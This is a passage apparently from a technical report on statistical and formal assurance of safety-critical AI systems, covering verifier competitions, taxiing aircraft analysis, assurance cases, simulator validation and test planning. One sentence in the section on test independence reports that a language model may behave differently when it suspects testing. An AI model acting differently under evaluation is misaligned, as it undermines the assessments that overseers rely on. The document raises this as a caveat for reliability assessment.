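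For images, the strict bound is close to 100% and therefore useless, because small regions around 10,000 test photographs contain practically none of the images a camera will record, which leaves nearly all of them unproved. Researchers instead report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which they can prove the right answer throughout a small region. One network in the 2026 competition classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and the verifier proved 66.0% of the photographs safe against pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range.

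The other 34% of the photographs consist of 16.5% that the network misclassified without any changes, 10.9% for which a small change fools the network, and 6.6% on which the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds each. Faster verifiers could therefore reduce the 34% only to about 27%, and further improvement would require a better network. Even then, the result would be a statistical estimate from a sample of photographs, with a proof for each one.

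### Network sizes and properties in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems. The previous year's competition had eight teams, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on seven sets of problems:

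| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate holds in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
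| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified object detector | not comparable | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network in the table but left more than a third of the problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, which contain more complicated operations. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel. In another set, about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a braking car's camera moves between two images.

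The collision-avoidance networks are the most encouraging case for safety engineering. They have only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's position, so a proof can cover a large part of their operating conditions. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on the verification problems for these networks and left some unfinished. Three of the tools now solve all 186 problems, each within about two minutes.

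A verifier is also software and can have faults. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 94 times. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the organisers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so few false proofs could be detected there. Since ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, an assessor should not rely on those 200 proofs without checking them further. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove most of this doubt.

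### Following errors through the whole system

A proof about one image doesn't show whether the vehicle stays safe, because safety also depends on when errors occur and whether several come in a row. Closed-loop analysis follows errors through the repeated cycle of perception, control and movement.

Researchers have studied this with an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees from each camera image. A controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

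Modelling every possible image would be impractical. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the camera and network with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. They calculate this table from a representative set of images, then combine it with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Software can then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

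A much simpler chain shows how this works. (The probabilities are invented, and far too high for a real aircraft.) The aircraft is either at the centre or near the edge. At the centre, the network is wrong on 1% of images, and each error moves the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, it is wrong on 10%, and each error takes the aircraft off the taxiway, while a correct estimate brings it back to the centre. Let $c_n$ and $e_n$ be the probabilities of being at the centre and at the edge after $n$ images:

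$$c_{n+1}=0.99\,c_n+0.9\,e_n,\qquad e_{n+1}=0.01\,c_n.$$

Starting from the centre, the aircraft has a 9% chance of leaving the taxiway within 100 images.

| Errors at the centre | Errors at the edge | Errors over all images | Leaves taxiway within 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.5% | 39% |

The second network is only slightly worse on average, but its extra errors happen when they are most dangerous to the aircraft. Training data could easily produce such a network, because aircraft are seldom near the edge and few images show the view from there.

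Păsăreanu and colleagues also add run-time guards, which use an analysis of the network to reject doubtful outputs. Suppose a guard catches 80% of the errors in the first row, and the aircraft then holds its position until the next image. The chance of leaving the taxiway falls more than twentyfold, from 9% to about 0.4%, because an accident requires two errors and the guard can catch either one. If the guard missed the second error whenever it missed the first, the reduction would be only about fivefold.

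The chain also assumes that errors depend only on the aircraft's position, but they also cluster in conditions such as low sun. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly addresses this by modeling perception separately for each environmental condition. This avoids averaging a high error rate in bad weather with a lower one in good weather, but errors can still cluster within one condition.

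*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats TaxiNet's estimates as arbitrary and works out the conditions they would have to satisfy for the aircraft to stay safe. This requires no error rates or representative images, but someone still has to show that the network meets those conditions, or check them while the aircraft is moving.

### Which guarantees are achievable?

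Bensalem and colleagues argued in 2023 that existing methods could not give provable guarantees for systems with learned components. In their view, verifiers can handle only small networks or changes to a few inputs, and methods that already have trouble with a few thousand lines of ordinary code are unlikely to work on millions of neurons. Learned components also lack a precise specification, and their failures are so easy to find that no one can claim such a component is perfect.

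They also divide a network's failure probability into a part due to imperfect training, a part due to the network's design and a part that no classifier could remove given the available data. If one image in 1,000 were so unclear that either of two labels was equally likely to be right, even the best classifier would be wrong on one image in 2,000. Better sensors or several images could lower that error rate, but more training could not.

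They conclude that developers should aim for statistical guarantees, meaning limits on the failure probability at a stated confidence. They propose establishing these for the component and then extending them to the whole system.

The argument about size is weaker now. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters, including some that allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The claim about provable guarantees is also too broad for small controllers, since the same tool proved six safety certificates for every state in the modelled range. Those proofs rely on a model of how the machine moves, so the real machine can still fail if that model is wrong.

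For image recognition, Bensalem and colleagues are still right. The competition's image properties mostly require that a network's answer stay the same after small changes to the image, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. A network that always answered "no pedestrian" would pass such a test on every image of an empty road. Certified accuracies of 66% or less are also far below any target for a safety-critical system.

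Recent tools are moving in the direction they proposed. When an exact proof would take too long, two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, can instead use conformal prediction, which gives a probabilistic guarantee based on a sample of runs. The taxiing studies likewise use measured error rates to calculate a failure probability for the whole aircraft.

A statistical guarantee still has the usual limits of testing. If a camera and a recognition network supplied the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, engineers could prove that the second network gives the right advice for the inputs it receives, but they would have only statistical evidence that those inputs are correct.

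## Uncertain operating conditions and imperfect simulators

With 100 million simulated emergencies, assessors can estimate a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ to within about 3%. But if 0.1% of real use takes place in conditions that the simulation left out, the true failure probability could be a hundred times higher. Running more simulations doesn't correct this error, or errors caused by wrong labels or by a simulator that overstates how well brakes work, but assessors can often calculate how far off the estimate could be as a result.

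### Inputs that are more common than assumed

Suppose that no input is more than $k$ times as frequent in use as the assessors assumed. Each term in the sum that defines the failure probability then grows by at most a factor of $k$, so

$$P_{\text{use}}\le k\,P_f.$$

The true value can come close to this limit. For the pedestrian braking system SMIRK, $k$ is about 17 if the share of cut-off pedestrians in its images rises from 0.6% to 10%. The limit is then 17 times the measured miss rate of 0.14%, or about 2.4%. The actual miss rate would be 2.2%, because nearly all the misses are in images of cut-off pedestrians.

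Assessors who know more about some conditions than others can use a separate factor for each. For example, three conditions might contribute 0.009%, 0.018% and 0.050% to an estimated failure probability of 0.077%. If the third could be up to three times as common as assumed, and the others up to 1.1 times, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.18%. Applying a factor of three to all three conditions would give 0.23%.

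For an individual user of a language model, $k$ can be very large. If one test question in 1,000 is about tax law and a tax adviser asks only about tax law, $k$ is 1,000 for that user.

If the test profile could be wrong by a factor of $k$, the usual 95% limit after $n$ tests without a failure rises from $3/n$ to $3k/n$, so a possible threefold error calls for three times as many tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to calculate confidence limits when the test profile differs from the profile in use. These limits depend on how accurately the profiles are described. For example, if rain is as common as the assessors assumed but heavier than in the tests, the true $k$ is larger than they think.

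### Use outside the tested conditions

When the assumed frequency of a condition is zero, any real use in it makes $k$ infinite, and the limit becomes useless. Let $q$ be the share of use outside the tested conditions and $p$ the failure probability inside them. Without evidence about performance outside, the assessor has to assume that every demand there ends in failure:

$$P\le(1-q)\,p+q.$$

With a proven $p$ of $10^{-5}$ and a $q$ of 0.1%, this guarantees only that the overall failure probability is at most about $10^{-3}$. For a car that drives 400 hours a year, 0.1% of driving time is 24 minutes, about the length of one unexpected snow shower. A guarantee of $10^{-4}$ would allow the car only about two minutes a year outside the tested conditions.

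The car probably won't fail on every demand in snow. If it fails on at most one in 100, the 24 minutes add only $10^{-5}$. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 tests in snow without a failure. Extra tests in clear weather would not lower the limit, however many were run.

### Doubt about the argument

Doubt about the safety argument itself adds to the failure probability in the same way. If there is a probability $d$ that the argument is wrong, the chance of failure on a given demand is at most $(1-d)p+d$. Someone who is 99.9% sure of a claimed failure probability of $10^{-5}$ can justify only about $10^{-3}$. Doubts about separate assumptions also add up, so an argument that needs five assumptions, each 99% certain, may have a 5% chance of being wrong.

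Out-of-scope use and doubt about the safety argument can give the same failure probability but affect a fleet differently. If 0.1% of demands occur in untested conditions where the cars always fail, a large fleet will have failures regularly. With a 0.1% chance that the safety argument is wrong, the fleet is almost certainly fine, but every car is dangerous if the argument is wrong.

When the doubt is about the design, assuming that the system is certain to fail is usually too pessimistic, because a car that has survived 4,600 realistic demands almost certainly doesn't fail on half of such demands. But a longer test doesn't reduce doubt about the test equipment itself.

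Assessors may also doubt whether the tests were independent. If the tests come in groups of ten so similar that they all succeed or fail together, 3,000 tests without a failure count as only 300, and the 95% limit on the failure probability rises from 0.1% to 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in the calculation and derives conservative limits for systems that have passed all their tests. Some language models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 more often produced statements suggesting it was being tested than other recent Claude models did.

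### One number from several kinds of evidence

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine several of these errors in one calculation. They use it in an assurance case, or safety case, to support the claim that the failure probability is below a target at a stated confidence. The other branch of the case supports the claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

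In their example, a car has to stop at stop signs in Germany, and a network looks for the signs in camera images. A failure is dangerous if the network misses a sign and there is no warning that its result may be wrong. The probability of a dangerous failure must not exceed 0.002, with 99.99% confidence.

1. **Testing.** Let $t$ be the upper confidence limit on the network's miss rate. The testers use 100,000 representative images of stop signs. A network with a true miss rate of 0.002 would miss about 200 of them, so to allow for chance, the network passes only if it misses fewer than 149.
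2. **Scope.** The car may cross into France, the signs may get a new design, and streets change over the years. From fleet data and expert judgement, the developers put the share of out-of-scope use, $q$, at 0.0005 and count all of it as failures. The condition $t(1-q)+q\le0.002$ then lowers the acceptable $t$ to 0.0015.
3. **Uncertainty estimates at runtime.** A monitor estimates how uncertain the network's result is in the current situation, for example in bad weather, and warns the car if the uncertainty is too high. The car can then slow down or ask the driver to take over. If the monitor catches 85 of 200 missed signs, the developers can claim at the required confidence that it catches a share $m$ of at least 0.30. The acceptable $t$ rises to 0.0021.
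4. **Detection of out-of-scope use.** Half of the out-of-scope use is abroad, and a check of the GPS position detects 99% of that half. The detected share, $g$, is 0.495, which raises the acceptable $t$ to 0.0025.
5. **Test-data quality.** Some images have the wrong label. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a missed sign, so the share of wrong labels, $\ell$, adds to the miss rate. Developers can estimate it by having several people label the same images. The example uses 0.001.

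| Evidence included | Highest acceptable $t$, all labels correct | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| + out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| + uncertainty monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| + GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

In a poster on the same method, *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, they give a single formula:

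$$P\le t\,(1-q-m)+q\,(1-g)+\ell\,(1-q).$$

This is stricter than the last row of the table. With the same inputs, it allows a $t$ of only 0.0011 instead of 0.0015, or about 70 misses in 100,000 images instead of about 105. The table assumes that the monitor also catches 30% of the missed signs that wrong labels hide, while the poster's formula assumes it catches none of them. The poster's assumption is safer because the developers could measure $m$ only on misses that the labels revealed.

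Ruling out wrong labels takes a lot of checking. A missed sign goes unnoticed only if the label is wrong in the same way as the network, so developers would not find these cases by rechecking the images on which the two disagree. They would have to recheck a random sample of the images on which the two agree, and they would need about 9,200 without an error to show with 99.99% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is mislabelled. Kläs and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most projects to clean the data until label errors no longer matter, so they include a term for them.

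They don't count programs that recognise unfamiliar images, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions to test them on. They still recommend using these programs as a last line of defence. They do count a GPS check, because its developers can estimate how often cars leave the country and how often the check detects this.

The out-of-scope share also grows with time, so the argument holds only for a limited time. Suppose tests give a $t$ of 0.0012, all labels are correct and there is no monitoring. The car then meets its target until $q$ reaches 0.0008. If $q$ starts at 0.0005 and grows by 0.0001 a year, the developers need new evidence after three years.

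The stated confidence is probably too high. The limits on $t$ and $m$ each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.02%. More seriously, the stated confidence requires the experts to be almost certain that $q$ is no higher than 0.0005, and few expert estimates deserve that much trust. If there were a 1% chance that $q$ was 0.01, the car would have a 1% chance of missing its target by a factor of about five.

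The formula also has no term for a biased choice of test images, but the factor $k$ could account for this. If the labels are correct and no kind of stop-sign image is more than 1.5 times as common on the road as in the test set, dividing the acceptable $t$ in the GPS row by $k = 1.5$ lowers it from 0.0025 to 0.0017. The monitor's share $m$ may also change with the mix of images, so the developers would need to check it separately.

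### Checking a simulator against reality

If the tests take place in a simulator, someone also has to show that its results match real ones. Annex III of the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 on driverless vehicles lists five properties that make a simulator credible. They are its capability, its accuracy, the correctness of its data and algorithms, its usability by trained staff, and its suitability for the vehicle and operating conditions in question. The assessment determines which tests the manufacturer may run in the simulator. The main steps are as follows:

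1. **Describe the simulator.** The manufacturer states its purpose, assumptions and known limits, and justifies how far simulated results may differ from real ones.
2. **Verify the software.** Engineers look for programming and numerical errors, search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour, and find out which inputs affect the results most.
3. **Validate it with real data.** They compare simulated and real results, such as detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking starts. They can do this for the models of the sensors, the vehicle and its surroundings separately, or for the whole simulator.
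4. **Quantify the uncertainty.** They estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the settings and the structure of the model, for example by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing. They calculate how these uncertainties affect the results and add safety margins where necessary.

The manufacturer records all of this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date for as long as the simulator is in use. The approval authority reviews the evidence and may carry out physical tests.

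The annex sets no numerical threshold for how closely simulated results must match real ones. The manufacturer sets one in its own analysis. This makes sense because a parking system and a motorway truck need different levels of accuracy, but it also lets the manufacturer influence how strict the check is.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. A simulator can correlate perfectly with reality and still underestimate the failure probability. Suppose the distance by which a real car stops short of a pedestrian is normally distributed, with a mean of 14 metres and a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the simulator always adds 2 metres. The correlation is 1, but the simulated failure probability is $3.2\times10^{-5}$ and the real one is $2.3\times10^{-4}$, about seven times higher.

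Paired tests, in which engineers repeat a real test in the simulator, give a direct limit. Let $e$ be the share of all tests that fail in reality although the simulator predicts a pass. Then

$$P_{\text{real}}\le P_{\text{simulated}}+e.$$

As with a surrogate model, 3,000 checks without such a case show only that $e$ is below 0.1%. A simulated failure probability of $10^{-6}$ therefore supports a claim of only about $10^{-3}$, unless there is other evidence that the simulator is right about rare failures. The regulation requires enough validation scenarios to show that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. This is hardest to show for crashes, because engineers have few real crashes to compare with simulated ones.

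The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 left these rules unchanged. The worldwide rules of June 2026 also require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A proposed addition, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The United Nations forum is also discussing whether simulations could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum has not yet settled the credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

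### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

Paired tests can also correct a simulator's results. Statisticians call the method control variates. Engineers run $n$ real tests with results $y_i$, simulate the same tests to get $s_i$, and simulate $N$ further tests to get $s'_j$. The corrected estimate of the real average is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i-b\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s'_j\right).$$

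The part in brackets shows whether the real tests happened to be easier or harder than usual. Suppose a car stops on average 10.2 metres short of a pedestrian in 100 real tests. In simulations of the same tests the average is 9.6 metres, but over 10,000 simulated tests it is only 9.0, so the real tests were probably too easy. With $b=0.9$, the corrected estimate is

$$10.2-0.9\times(9.6-9.0)=9.66\text{ metres}.$$

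A constant error in the simulator doesn't matter, because it cancels out when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

The best value of $b$ is the covariance of real and simulated results divided by the variance of the simulated results, times $N/(N+n)$. With that value, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results of the same test. If simulation is free, $N$ can be as large as the engineers like, and the expression in brackets approaches $1-\rho^2$. At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.19, so 19 real tests do the work of 100, a saving of 81%.

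| Correlation | Real tests saved, unlimited simulation | Five extra simulated tests per real test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 82% |

### Measured savings

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to real drives and a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. At intersections, it used 138 paired tests and 781 extra simulated ones. The variance of the estimated average distance to the closest vehicle fell by 82.9%, making the estimate as precise as one from 807 real tests alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, high enough for a 99% reduction with unlimited simulation. So the main limit was the number of simulated tests, which are much easier to add than real ones. On curvy roads, with 75 paired and 423 extra simulated tests, the variance fell by 69.5%.

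The method did little for a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real speed errors was 0.07, so simulation saved practically no real tests. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 paired tests to train a small network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%, because the tests used for training could not also count towards the estimate. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, this is equivalent to running about 6% more real tests. Luo and colleagues give a figure of 38%, which would apply only if the training data required no extra real tests, for example because they came from an earlier project.

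Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested robot arms that pick up objects and put them down. Their method, SureSim, uses a similar correction called prediction-powered inference. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, made a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and simulated up to about 2,100 further objects. Each estimate used 60 paired tests:

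| Robot program | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to put a tomato on a plate | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General program, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General program, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

In the last case, the researchers had left out the hardest starting position. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it couldn't predict the small differences among the rest. A simulator's correlation with reality therefore depends on the set of tests as well as the simulator.

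SureSim saves fewer real tests than the formula suggests. At a correlation of 0.72, unlimited simulation could save 52% of real tests, but SureSim in effect fixes $b$ at 1. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this lowers the saving to 44%, and at correlations below 0.5 it would make the estimate less precise than one from real tests alone. SureSim also uses wider confidence intervals, which are valid for any number of tests.

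That caution is needed because control-variate intervals rely on a variance estimated from the paired tests, which can be too low when there are few tests. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one version of a simulator as reality, which gave them many more results for calculating the true average. As they added simulated tests, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often. For a safety claim, a method that saves fewer tests is better than one that overstates its confidence.

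### Why rare failures are harder

Distances and partial scores vary from test to test, so the simulator has variation to predict, whereas dangerous failures are binary and rare. For rare failures, $\rho^2$ is approximately the share of real failures that the simulator predicts, multiplied by the share of its failure predictions that are correct. Saving 81% of real tests therefore requires, for example, a simulator that predicts 90% of real failures and is right in 90% of its failure predictions. A simulator that predicts every real failure, but also nine false ones for each real one, saves only 10%.

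Predicting individual failures is difficult even with a good simulator. Badithela and colleagues found that repeated real trials from the same starting position could end differently because of small changes in lighting or the object's position. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in one kind of light and none otherwise. Even a simulator that gave exactly the right probability in every situation could not predict which pedestrians the detector would miss. It would reduce the number of real tests needed by at most about 10%.

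The robot researchers reduced this problem by giving partial scores for incomplete successes and averaging each simulated test over 20 slightly different positions. In the tomato experiment, they also averaged the real scores over five starting positions. Averaging five real tests of a safety-critical system hardly helps, because all five will almost always succeed.

Engineers also need real failures to measure the correlation. If the failure probability is $10^{-5}$, 138 paired tests will almost certainly contain none. The real results are then all the same, so the estimated covariance and $b$ are both zero. The simulations drop out of the formula, and the estimated failure probability is zero. Even if the engineers knew that the correlation was 0.9, they would need 1.9 million real tests instead of 10 million to estimate the failure probability to within 10%.

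Measuring the safety margin instead of counting failures can restore a high correlation, but an average margin of 10 metres reveals little about how often the margin falls to zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages, not the risk of extreme results. They also assume the tests are a random sample of real use, although companies often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous situations.

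As a compromise, engineers could correct the simulated frequency of a less rare event, such as stopping less than a metre from the pedestrian. If this happens in 1% of emergencies, 3,000 paired tests contain about 30 cases, enough to estimate the correlation roughly. Engineers would still depend on the simulator to estimate how many of these near misses become collisions.

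## Finding the cheapest combination of design changes and tests

A team can lower a failure probability with stronger brakes, a better network, a monitor or a narrower set of approved conditions, and each choice also changes how much testing it needs. The design part of the problem has a standard form:

$$\min_x\; c(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(x)\le T.$$

Here $x$ describes the design, $c(x)$ is its cost, $p(x)$ is its failure probability and $T$ is the target. In reliability-based design optimisation, engineers minimise $c(x)$ subject to $p(x) \le T$. *A Two-Level Kriging-Based Approach with Active Learning for Solving Time-Variant Risk Optimization* (Kroetz, Moustapha and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with risk optimisation, which has no fixed target and instead minimises the sum of $c(x)$ and the expected cost of failure, as van Dantzig did for dikes.

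### A loop inside a loop

The obvious method is to propose a design in an outer loop and estimate its failure probability in an inner loop. Subset simulation usually takes 1,000 to 10,000 runs per design, so searching through 200 designs would take 200,000 to 2 million runs. *Quantile-based optimization under uncertainties using adaptive Kriging surrogate models* (2016) rules out methods like subset simulation inside an optimisation loop. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) cites a popular crash-safety problem on which two standard methods needed 3,324 and 26,984 evaluations, for a reliability of only 90%.

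*High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) describes several shortcuts. Some methods replace the simulations in the inner loop with an approximate formula. Single-loop methods replace the probability constraint with a condition that the best design must satisfy. Decoupled methods alternate between solving an ordinary design optimisation problem and checking the resulting design's reliability.

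Engineers can also fit one surrogate model to both the design settings and the random inputs, so that a run for one design provides information about similar designs. The framework in *Surrogate-assisted reliability-based design optimization* (2019) adds runs to the surrogate as the search proceeds. Kroetz and colleagues use two surrogates, one for the limit-state function and one for the total cost of a design.

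### Counting near-failures

A count of failures is awkward to optimise even when each run takes little compute. If a slightly stronger beam doesn't turn any simulated failures into successes, the count stays the same, and the optimiser gets no signal that the change helped.

The buffered failure probability avoids this by including near-failures. It is the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose safety margins average zero. Suppose the six smallest margins in 10,000 simulated emergencies are −3, −1, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 2 metres. The two negative margins are collisions, so the ordinary failure probability is $2\times10^{-4}$. The five smallest margins add up to zero, so the buffered failure probability is $5\times10^{-4}$. It is never lower than the ordinary one, and it responds to small improvements in any of the five margins.

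Byun, de Oliveira and Royset (2022), in *S-BORM*, use it to design systems with many components. For $N$ equally likely simulated cases $v_i$ and a safety margin $g$, the constraint becomes

$$\gamma+\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\,-g(x,v_i)-\gamma\bigr)\le0,$$

where the optimiser also chooses the number $\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma=-1.5$ makes the left side exactly zero at $T=5\times10^{-4}$.

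One of their test problems is a beam propped up by a bar. The cost is twice the beam's average strength plus the bar's:

| Buffered target | Cost | Ordinary failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 2,334 | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,743 | $2.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | 3,091 | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ |

Each tenfold reduction in failure probability costs roughly the same amount, as assumed in the simplest cost curve for setting a target. The designs are about three times safer than their nominal targets, which makes them more expensive. Interpolating between the first two rows suggests that a beam with an ordinary failure probability of $10^{-3}$ would cost about 2,520, or 8% less than the beam in the second row.

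The search for the second design took 0.1 seconds, but it evaluated simple formulas 2.8 million times. With a simulator that takes a minute per run, the same search would take more than five years, so it would still need a surrogate.

### A safer wing for 1% more

Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov (2025), in *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design*, optimised an aircraft wing at NASA. The wing fails if it starts to flutter or if its stress exceeds a limit. Its cost is a weighted combination of mass and drag. To save computing time, they optimised most of the designs for only 50 randomly drawn conditions, then checked each design in 10,000.

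| How they designed the wing | Cost | Failures in 10,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| For one average condition | 3.12 | 6,730 |
| For 50 conditions, lowest cost | 3.25 | 160 |
| Same, with four conditions made harsher | 3.31 | 38 |
| For the 50 conditions plus 17 that the third wing failed | 3.28 | 0 |
| For 50 conditions, ignoring cost | 3.81 | 0 |

Compared with the second wing, the fourth costs 1% more and eliminates all 160 failures. The fifth also had no failures in the test but costs 17% more than the second. Zero failures in 10,000 conditions shows with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below $3\times10^{-4}$. This holds only if the conditions in the final check were new, because a wing designed around 17 known failures will pass those 17.

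Developers of neural networks also add failed cases to their training data, but they can't calculate in advance how much safer the network will become or what that will cost. In practice, they usually choose between a few distinct options.

### From one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000

Take a pedestrian detector that fails on one demand in 1,000 and has a target of one in 10,000. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Rainy nights make up 5% of its use and cause 92% of its failures. If the company doesn't allow the system to operate on rainy nights, the failure probability in the remaining use is

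$$\frac{0.08\times10^{-3}}{0.95}=8.4\times10^{-5}.$$

To find such a condition, the developers need a separate failure probability for each situation, which is what *CUBICS* (2026) estimates.

Suppose each 1% of use is worth €400,000 over the product's life, and each test costs €10. Retraining costs €1 million for every reduction in the failure probability by a factor of $e$. A strong monitor costs €3 million, catches 98% of failures and wrongly interrupts 1% of use. A simple monitor costs €1 million, catches 80% of failures and wrongly interrupts 0.5% of use. The fallback ends dangerously one time in 1,000. The number of tests in the table is enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target, and to give the system at least an 80% chance of passing.

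| Option | Failure probability | Cost of change and lost use | Tests | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude rainy nights | $8.4\times10^{-5}$ | €2.0 million | 2.3 million | €25 million |
| Retrain | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | €3.0 million | 194,000 | €4.9 million |
| Strong monitor | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | €3.4 million | 92,000 | €4.3 million |
| Exclude rainy nights and add the simple monitor | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | €3.2 million | 63,000 | €3.8 million |

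Excluding rainy nights is the cheapest change but by far the most expensive to verify, because distinguishing 8.4 failures in 100,000 from 10 takes a very large number of tests. Designing for a failure rate well below the target costs more, but the savings on tests exceed the extra cost. The combination in the last row is cheapest as long as 1% of use is worth less than about €510,000. Above that, the strong monitor is cheapest.

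The exclusion also has to prevent nearly all rainy-night use. Without a monitor, the system misses its target if more than 1.6% of that use happens anyway, perhaps because rain starts during a journey. With the simple monitor, the failure probability would be about $3\times10^{-5}$ even if 5% happened, provided the monitor works equally well in the rain. The developers should also check the exclusion with new data, because they chose rainy nights after seeing where the failures were, and some of that pattern may be chance. If people drive themselves on those nights, pedestrians still face some risk.

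Retraining on rainy nights alone would be a poor plan. The other conditions use up 80% of the target failure probability, so the probability of failure on rainy nights would have to fall from 1.84% to 0.04%, a 46-fold reduction.

### What a test is worth

Before choosing, the company could pay for a pilot study of the simple monitor. Such a study is worth buying only if its result could change the decision. Its value is the expected cost of the best choice now, minus the expected cost of choosing after the result is known:

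$$V=\min_d E[C(d)]-E\bigl[\min_d E[C(d)\mid\text{result}]\bigr],$$

where $C(d)$ is the cost of decision $d$.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the simple monitor won't work. The company would discover this only after spending €1.6 million on the monitor and its tests, and would then have to pay €4.3 million for the other option. The expected cost of trying the combination is

$$0.7\times3.8+0.3\times5.9=€4.43\text{ million},$$

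so the strong monitor, at €4.3 million, is the better choice without a pilot. If a pilot reliably revealed whether the simple monitor works, the expected cost would fall to $0.7\times3.8+0.3\times4.3=€3.95$ million. The pilot is therefore worth up to €350,000. If the strong monitor were €1 million cheaper, the company would choose it whatever the pilot showed, and the pilot would be worth nothing.

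The costs must include harm to other people, as they must when choosing a target. If there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden fault that would do €100 million of harm, a test that is certain to find the fault is worth up to €1 million, provided the fault is cheap to fix.

### Stopping a test early

Testers can save money by checking the results as they come in, but they need a rule that doesn't give bad systems extra chances to pass. Abraham Wald developed a solution in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After $n$ demands with $k$ failures, the testers calculate

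$$R=e^{n(T-p_1)}\left(\frac{p_1}{T}\right)^k,$$

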